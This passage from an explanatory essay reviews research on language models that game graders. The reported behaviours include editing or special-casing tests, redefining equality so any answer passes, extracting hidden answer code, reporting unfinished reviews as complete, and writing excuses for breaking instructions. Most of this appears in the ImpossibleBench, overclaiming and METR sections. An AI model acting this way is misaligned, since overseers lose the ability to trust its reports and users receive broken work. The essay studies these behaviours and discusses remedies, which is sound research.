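Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that this close match came from familiar wording. A model learns which strings of words go together, so it should respond sensibly to text like its training text, but it won't necessarily respond like a person when a small change in wording greatly changes the meaning. They altered a few words in each of 30 scenarios and had people and models rate the original and new versions. These are some of the average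 ratings, on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to +4 (very moral), with GPT-4o mini as the model.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbor could get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly mosquito could get in | 1.22 | −3.28 |
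| Always pays off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Always pays off debts before buying food for their children | −0.32 | 3.81 |

People changed their ratings sharply when the scenarios were reworded, while GPT-4o mini barely changed its own. Even Centaur, which its developers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, did not match people's ratings of the reworded scenarios. Different models also gave very different answers to the new versions. Some of the rewordings are odd, and a model may have taken "mosquito" for a typo. GPT-4o mini was also a small model, and larger or newer ones would probably notice the difference between "shaming" and "shaving". But a researcher who wants to use a model in a new experiment has to know in advance that it will respond as people do, and checking this requires running the experiment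 on people.

The same ratings show why GPT-4o's *d* values looked so large. Ratings of the original debt scenario had a standard deviation of 1.46 in people and 0.14 in the model, so a one-point shift would be a *d* of about 0.7 in people and about 7 in the model.

Schröder and colleagues found that models respond too little to words that matter. Cummins and colleagues suspect that they also respond too much to irrelevant wording. Both problems make it risky to infer a humanlike process from a humanlike result. The risk is particularly clear for the choice effect, which GPT-4o showed and 4,898 students did not. Lehr and colleagues suggest that their results bear on theories of human consistency, because they indicate that language alone can transmit the tendency. But GPT-4o may instead have learned psychologists' account of the tendency, including a part that now looks wrong.

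### The age of the models

GPT-4o, o1-preview, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and the three models in Kundu and Goswami's test all date from 2024 or early 2025. Lehr and colleagues ran their first study in October 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since. There is no known replication of the Putin experiment on a model from 2026. Lerman's study is the most recent test here, but it concerns persuasion by outside evidence.

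Newer models could show larger or smaller attitude shifts. Many write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which might lead them to ignore the essay when a prompt tells them to. But the reasoning becomes part of the input, so a model that writes a page justifying its essay has more text to be consistent with. A newer model may also recognize a famous experiment and reproduce the published result. Training with rewards could also change the pattern. A replication would need only about 900 short conversations per model, and adding a condition with the essay removed would take little extra work.

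## What happens when language models are rewarded for apparent success

The attitude experiments on GPT-4o and Gemma never gave a model a task it could fail. Reinforcement learning gives a model thousands of such tasks and strengthens whatever behavior scores well. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another model, and it can usually check only part of what the developers wanted. Apparent success is whatever the grader accepts, whether or not the model met the intended goal.

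A student who redefines "good at mathematics" is softening a disappointment, but a language model can come to favor a convenient reading of its task simply because that reading earns more reward.

### How a lenient reading wins

Suppose developers ask a model to fix a fault in a program. Under the intended reading, the model has to find the cause and repair it, which it manages 30 percent of the time. Under a lenient reading, it only has to make the error message go away, which it manages 90 percent of the time. The grader notices the missing repair in half of those cases and accepts the rest. If the reward is 1 for an accepted result and 0 otherwise, the model averages 0.30 under the intended reading and 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 under the lenient one.

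Suppose also that the model starts by taking the lenient reading in 5 attempts out of 100, so the odds are 5 to 95. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies these odds by *e* to the power of the difference in reward. Here the difference is 0.15, so the odds grow by a factor of about 1.16 each round. They have to grow nineteenfold before the lenient reading is as common as the intended one, which takes about 20 rounds. The table shows the share of attempts that use the lenient reading under three graders.

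| Round | Grader accepts half of the lenient results | Accepts a third | Accepts a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 51% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 95% | 5% | 0.3% |

The lenient reading earns less than honest work whenever the grader accepts fewer than one lenient result in three, because 0.90 × 1/3 is the 0.30 that honest work earns. That limit depends on how hard the task is. If the model could repair the fault 90 percent of the time and hide the message 95 percent of the time, hiding the message would earn more only if the grader accepted more than about 95 percent of the fakes. If it could repair the fault only 5 percent of the time, hiding the message would earn more even if the grader caught 17 fakes out of 18. A grader strict enough for easy tasks can therefore be much too lax for hard ones.

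This calculation includes no discomfort, pride or wish to believe anything. In real training, a model does not choose between two labeled readings, and developers may improve the grader when they notice the problem. Reward can only reinforce behavior that occurs, so the initial 5 percent matters. But a few lenient attempts are likely from the start, because models learn from human text, which contains many quick fixes presented as repairs.

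### Excuses for breaking later instructions

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what a model writes when it has been rewarded in training for one behavior and is then instructed to do the opposite. They trained Meta's small Llama 3 8B Instruct model in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In each of the other four, the model gave advice on a choice, and they rewarded it for recommending one type of option, which was either the risky one, the safe one, the one with the quick payoff or the one with the larger but later payoff.

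Each setting had only 230 to 238 training examples. The model wrote 16 responses to each example, and training pushed it toward the best-scoring response and away from the worst. Within ten rounds, its average score was usually at or near the maximum.

Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models new examples along with written principles that contradicted their training. The longer a model had trained, the less it followed the principles and the more its written reasoning contained excuses for breaking them. One model, instructed to choose the option with the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff on the grounds that the person might not need the later one in a year. Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

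To measure this, the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). One researcher also rated 50 examples by hand. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, the agreement score was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

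The advice settings are the most informative because training ran in both directions. Models that had learned to recommend the sure thing found reasons to ignore principles favoring risk, and models that had learned to recommend the gamble did the same with principles favoring caution. The excuses changed with the advice that was rewarded, so they probably don't reflect an opinion about risk that the models already had.

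Training did not reward the excuses themselves. In the advice settings, the score depended on the recommendation, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting. Howe and Carroll call the excuses motivated reasoning, which implies that the model had a desired outcome. An explanation that assumes less is that the model wrote excuses because they fitted both the principles in its prompt and the answer that training had made likely.

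The prompts in the main experiments may also have encouraged the models to make excuses. In the advice settings, the prompt asked the model what it believed the right answer was before asking it to work through the principles. Models that were simply told to follow the principles obeyed more often, but in most settings they still obeyed less as training went on. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and report no error bars. They also doubt that a developer would train only on rewards that contradict its own written principles. When judging a model by the reasons it gives, it helps to check what it did as well.

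### Passing the tests instead of doing the task

Howe and Carroll rewarded the unwanted behavior directly. With coding tasks, the more common worry is that a model will satisfy the tests and ignore the request. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured this with tasks that a model could pass only by breaking its instructions. They altered the tests in two established sets of programming problems to contradict the written descriptions. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the description over the tests, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

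When the researchers made tasks impossible by changing one expected answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of those that involved faults in real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of the shorter, self-contained problems. When they instead added a contradictory test next to the original, it passed 54 percent of the software project tasks. The gap between the two kinds of task fits the calculation, in which a lenient reading helps most when honest success is hard. But the models also had more tools for the software projects, which may have given them more ways to cheat.

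Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer. The closest match to criterion redefinition was code that changed what "equal" meant, so that any answer counted as equal to the expected one.

The wording of the request made a large difference on the shorter problems. With the contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 percent of cases under a loose prompt and 1 percent under the strictest one. On the software projects, a looser prompt raised its rate only from 54 to 66 percent. Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's rate on those projects dropped from 54 to 9 percent, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, dropped from 49 to 12. The same option reduced cheating much less in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

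All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives later figures for a different set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of them, or 20 percent when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 percent. The summary also lists "silently reinterpreting problems" among the behaviors testers saw, but gives no rate for it.

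In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its security exercises had attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1 percent. The behavior may be easier to reduce than these results suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. However, this is a single test that OpenAI designed and reported itself, and exceeding permissions is only one way to satisfy a grader without doing the task.

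### Reporting unfinished work as done

A model can also do part of a task and report having done all of it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for this on five file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Most models ran each job 20 times. Every model could take in all the files for a job at once, so a lack of room could not explain skipped files. The study also used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if the model had seen even one line found only in that file.

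The model left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. It admitted the gap in 20 percent of these incomplete runs, did not mention it in 27 percent and claimed a complete review in 53 percent. When it falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent when it covered every file. It missed even more, 77 percent, when it admitted the gap, but in those runs the users knew that the review was partial.

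These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues adjusted the jobs until they reliably brought out the behavior. Another model also judged whether each report was misleading. But comparing a report's claims with a record of which files the tested model opened requires no guess about that model's intentions.

OpenAI had already tried a remedy for this kind of false report. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. In the bug-fixing example, suppose an honest admission of failure earns 0.4. A model that follows the intended reading then earns 0.30 for its successes and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for admitting its failures, or 0.58 in all. A model that follows the lenient reading earns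 0.45, or 0.49 if it also admits failure in the 10 percent of cases where the message would not go away. The intended reading now earns more, even though the grader is as easy to fool as before.

The GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that intervention, still claimed a complete review in 48 percent of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 94 percent of them. The intervention may still have helped, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the models would have behaved without it. It is also possible that a model that learns to admit failure on impossible tasks does not learn to admit it on tasks that are possible but long.

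False reports are common in ordinary work too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs on their own. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. In one report, an agent said it had repaired a database by adding code to create the missing tables. The code it added threw away every instruction it was supposed to run, and the developer got the same error again.

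The 37 percent includes mistaken technical explanations, which don't necessarily overstate success. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated success. But users may challenge claims of success more often than other claims, because a broken program is easy to notice.

*AgentSWE* (2026) gives better evidence that errors in agents' reports tend to overstate success. It had coding agents build other agents and compared each final report with the record of the work. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was wrong. If the errors came from honest confusion, some reports should have understated the work. In one of the nine false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program that differed from every version it had run.

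### Did the model change its standard or only its report?

Ryan Greenblatt proposed the name "apparent-success-seeking" for this pattern in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The essay is based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He describes models that skipped the harder parts of large tasks, listed at length what they had done and barely mentioned the rest. When another model pointed out the gaps, they replied that the missing part was future work, or that they lacked time, although there was no time limit.

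Yet when Greenblatt asked directly whether the model had followed the full instructions, it typically answered no right away. A student who has redefined "good at mathematics" would answer yes if asked whether they were good at it. The models' answer suggests that they could still apply the original standard and had only been lenient in their reports. But Greenblatt also found the models very responsive to any hint from a human user, so the question itself may have prompted the no.

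In the AISI tests, by contrast, models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time when testers asked afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A model that defends a banned shortcut may be applying a looser standard, or it may have learned that people who have just broken a rule usually defend themselves.

An experimenter could test whether a model has redefined success or only misreported its work by having it write down, before it starts, what would count as finishing. After the work, the experimenter would ask the model again, along with a fresh copy that has seen only the task. If the working model's second list is looser than its first and the fresh copy's is not, something during the work loosened its standard. If all three lists agree and the final report is still false, the model has misreported its work without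 redefining success. Commitment reduced bias in Ebersole's child care experiment, so writing the first list might itself make the model more honest, and the experimenter would need some runs without that step.

### One model and three scores

The people who measure a model also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, faced this decision in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It usually reports a 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model keeps running.

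METR counted a model as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
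|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

To see how the spread arises, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. Leaving out the four it cheated on gives 3 out of 6, or 50 percent, but from fewer tasks. In METR's case, excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

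METR's prior rule gives 11.3 hours, but METR does not consider even that figure robust. The rule treats a model that cheated on a task as unable to do it, which may be untrue, and any cheating that METR missed would make the figure too high. METR also says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it does not think GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of the best other models.

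OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. METR also published all three figures with the rule behind each, a kind of disclosure that Oklahoma's education department failed to make when its pass mark dropped.

### What carries over from people

Vague criteria can make it easier for people to flatter themselves and for language models to cheat, but for different reasons. Logg and colleagues found that defining a trait more clearly reduced or removed self-flattering ratings, and Zhong and colleagues found that a stricter prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems. People can choose a definition they like when a trait is vague, whereas a model given a vague task has several readings that a grader might accept.

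Institutions, like language models, can be rewarded for appearing to succeed. Mutual funds that changed their benchmarks attracted more money, much as a model earns a higher score by overselling its report. Neither reward depends on whether anyone believes in the new standard. A trained model may therefore be more like an organization with a target to meet than like a disappointed student.

The fit is poor in other respects.

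| | Disappointed person | Model trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The original goal | Her own, held before the result | The developers' intention, which the model may never have had |
| What favors the convenient reading | Relief, self-respect or reputation | A higher score |
| Effect of one failure | She may think less of the goal the same day | Almost none, since the change builds up over many rounds |
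| What should reduce it | Clear criteria and perhaps a feeling of security | Clear criteria, better checks and credit for admitting failure |

The most important difference is that the model has no prior goal. A person who reinterprets a goal has moved away from something she wanted. In the bug-fixing example, the model never wanted to repair the bug, so the only goal being reinterpreted is the developers'. Instructions complicate this because they present the model with a goal before it starts work. But Howe and Carroll's models had acquired their habits before they saw the principles, and they interpreted the principles to fit those habits. The student, by contrast, already had a goal and reinterpreted it to fit a later result.

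Self-image is harder to rule out completely, and Lehr and colleagues think GPT-4o has something that functions like one. But the calculation produces the lenient reading without any self-image, so false claims of success are not evidence that a model is protecting one. An experiment like those of Vohs and colleagues could test for a self-image by having the model write about its values before it reports on a failed task. If that made its reports more honest and other writing exercises did not, the reward explanation would be incomplete.

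### The case for calling it a training error

Some researchers think the comparison with people does more harm than good. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations that come entirely from machine learning. In specification gaming, the model satisfies the measure used in training without achieving what that measure was supposed to stand for, as in the bug-fixing example. In goal misgeneralization, the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. Doing the work and reporting it done therefore earned the same reward, so the model never learned the difference. The difference appears only later, when the work becomes long or tedious but reporting it done is still easy.

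These explanations are worth taking seriously because they call for different fixes. A stricter grader should fix specification gaming, but it would not fix goal misgeneralization, because in that case the grader never accepted a false report. Developers would instead have to add tasks where doing the work and reporting success do not coincide. Asking what the model was trying to protect would not lead them to either fix. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

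*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, carries the objection further by arguing that overselling is a reflex left over from training and not the pursuit of any goal. Its evidence is that the behavior does not adapt: it is easy to get Claude Opus to acknowledge that a user dislikes inflated reports, but nearly impossible to get it to stop writing them. An agent that wanted to please or even fool the user would change its approach once it knew that this one failed.

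*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) is the main evidence on the other side. Models were trained further on invented documents. Some said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and others said the reverse. A model from late in reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise far more often when the documents said that the grader preferred completion, with a rate of 87 percent by the end. If this behavior were a fixed reflex, it should not have depended on what the model had read about its grader.

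The post accepts that result and limits its claim to everyday use, where no grader is present. Commenters replied that models also cheat regularly in everyday coding. Both sides may be right about different situations, since a model could adjust to a grader when its input suggests one and otherwise act from habit. Greenblatt suspects that the models have a mixture of drives and rules of thumb that did well in training, and does not think they are pursuing a coherent goal of their own. He writes that he would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but that traits which go together in people need not go together in a model.

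The objection applies most strongly to explanations that mention feelings or pride, since the results of all the studies can be explained without them. It applies less to the word "reinterpretation", which describes a change in what counts as success without specifying the cause. A developer who finds that a model has become less strict about what counts as "done" still has to explain the change, and the first thing to examine is what the grader accepted.
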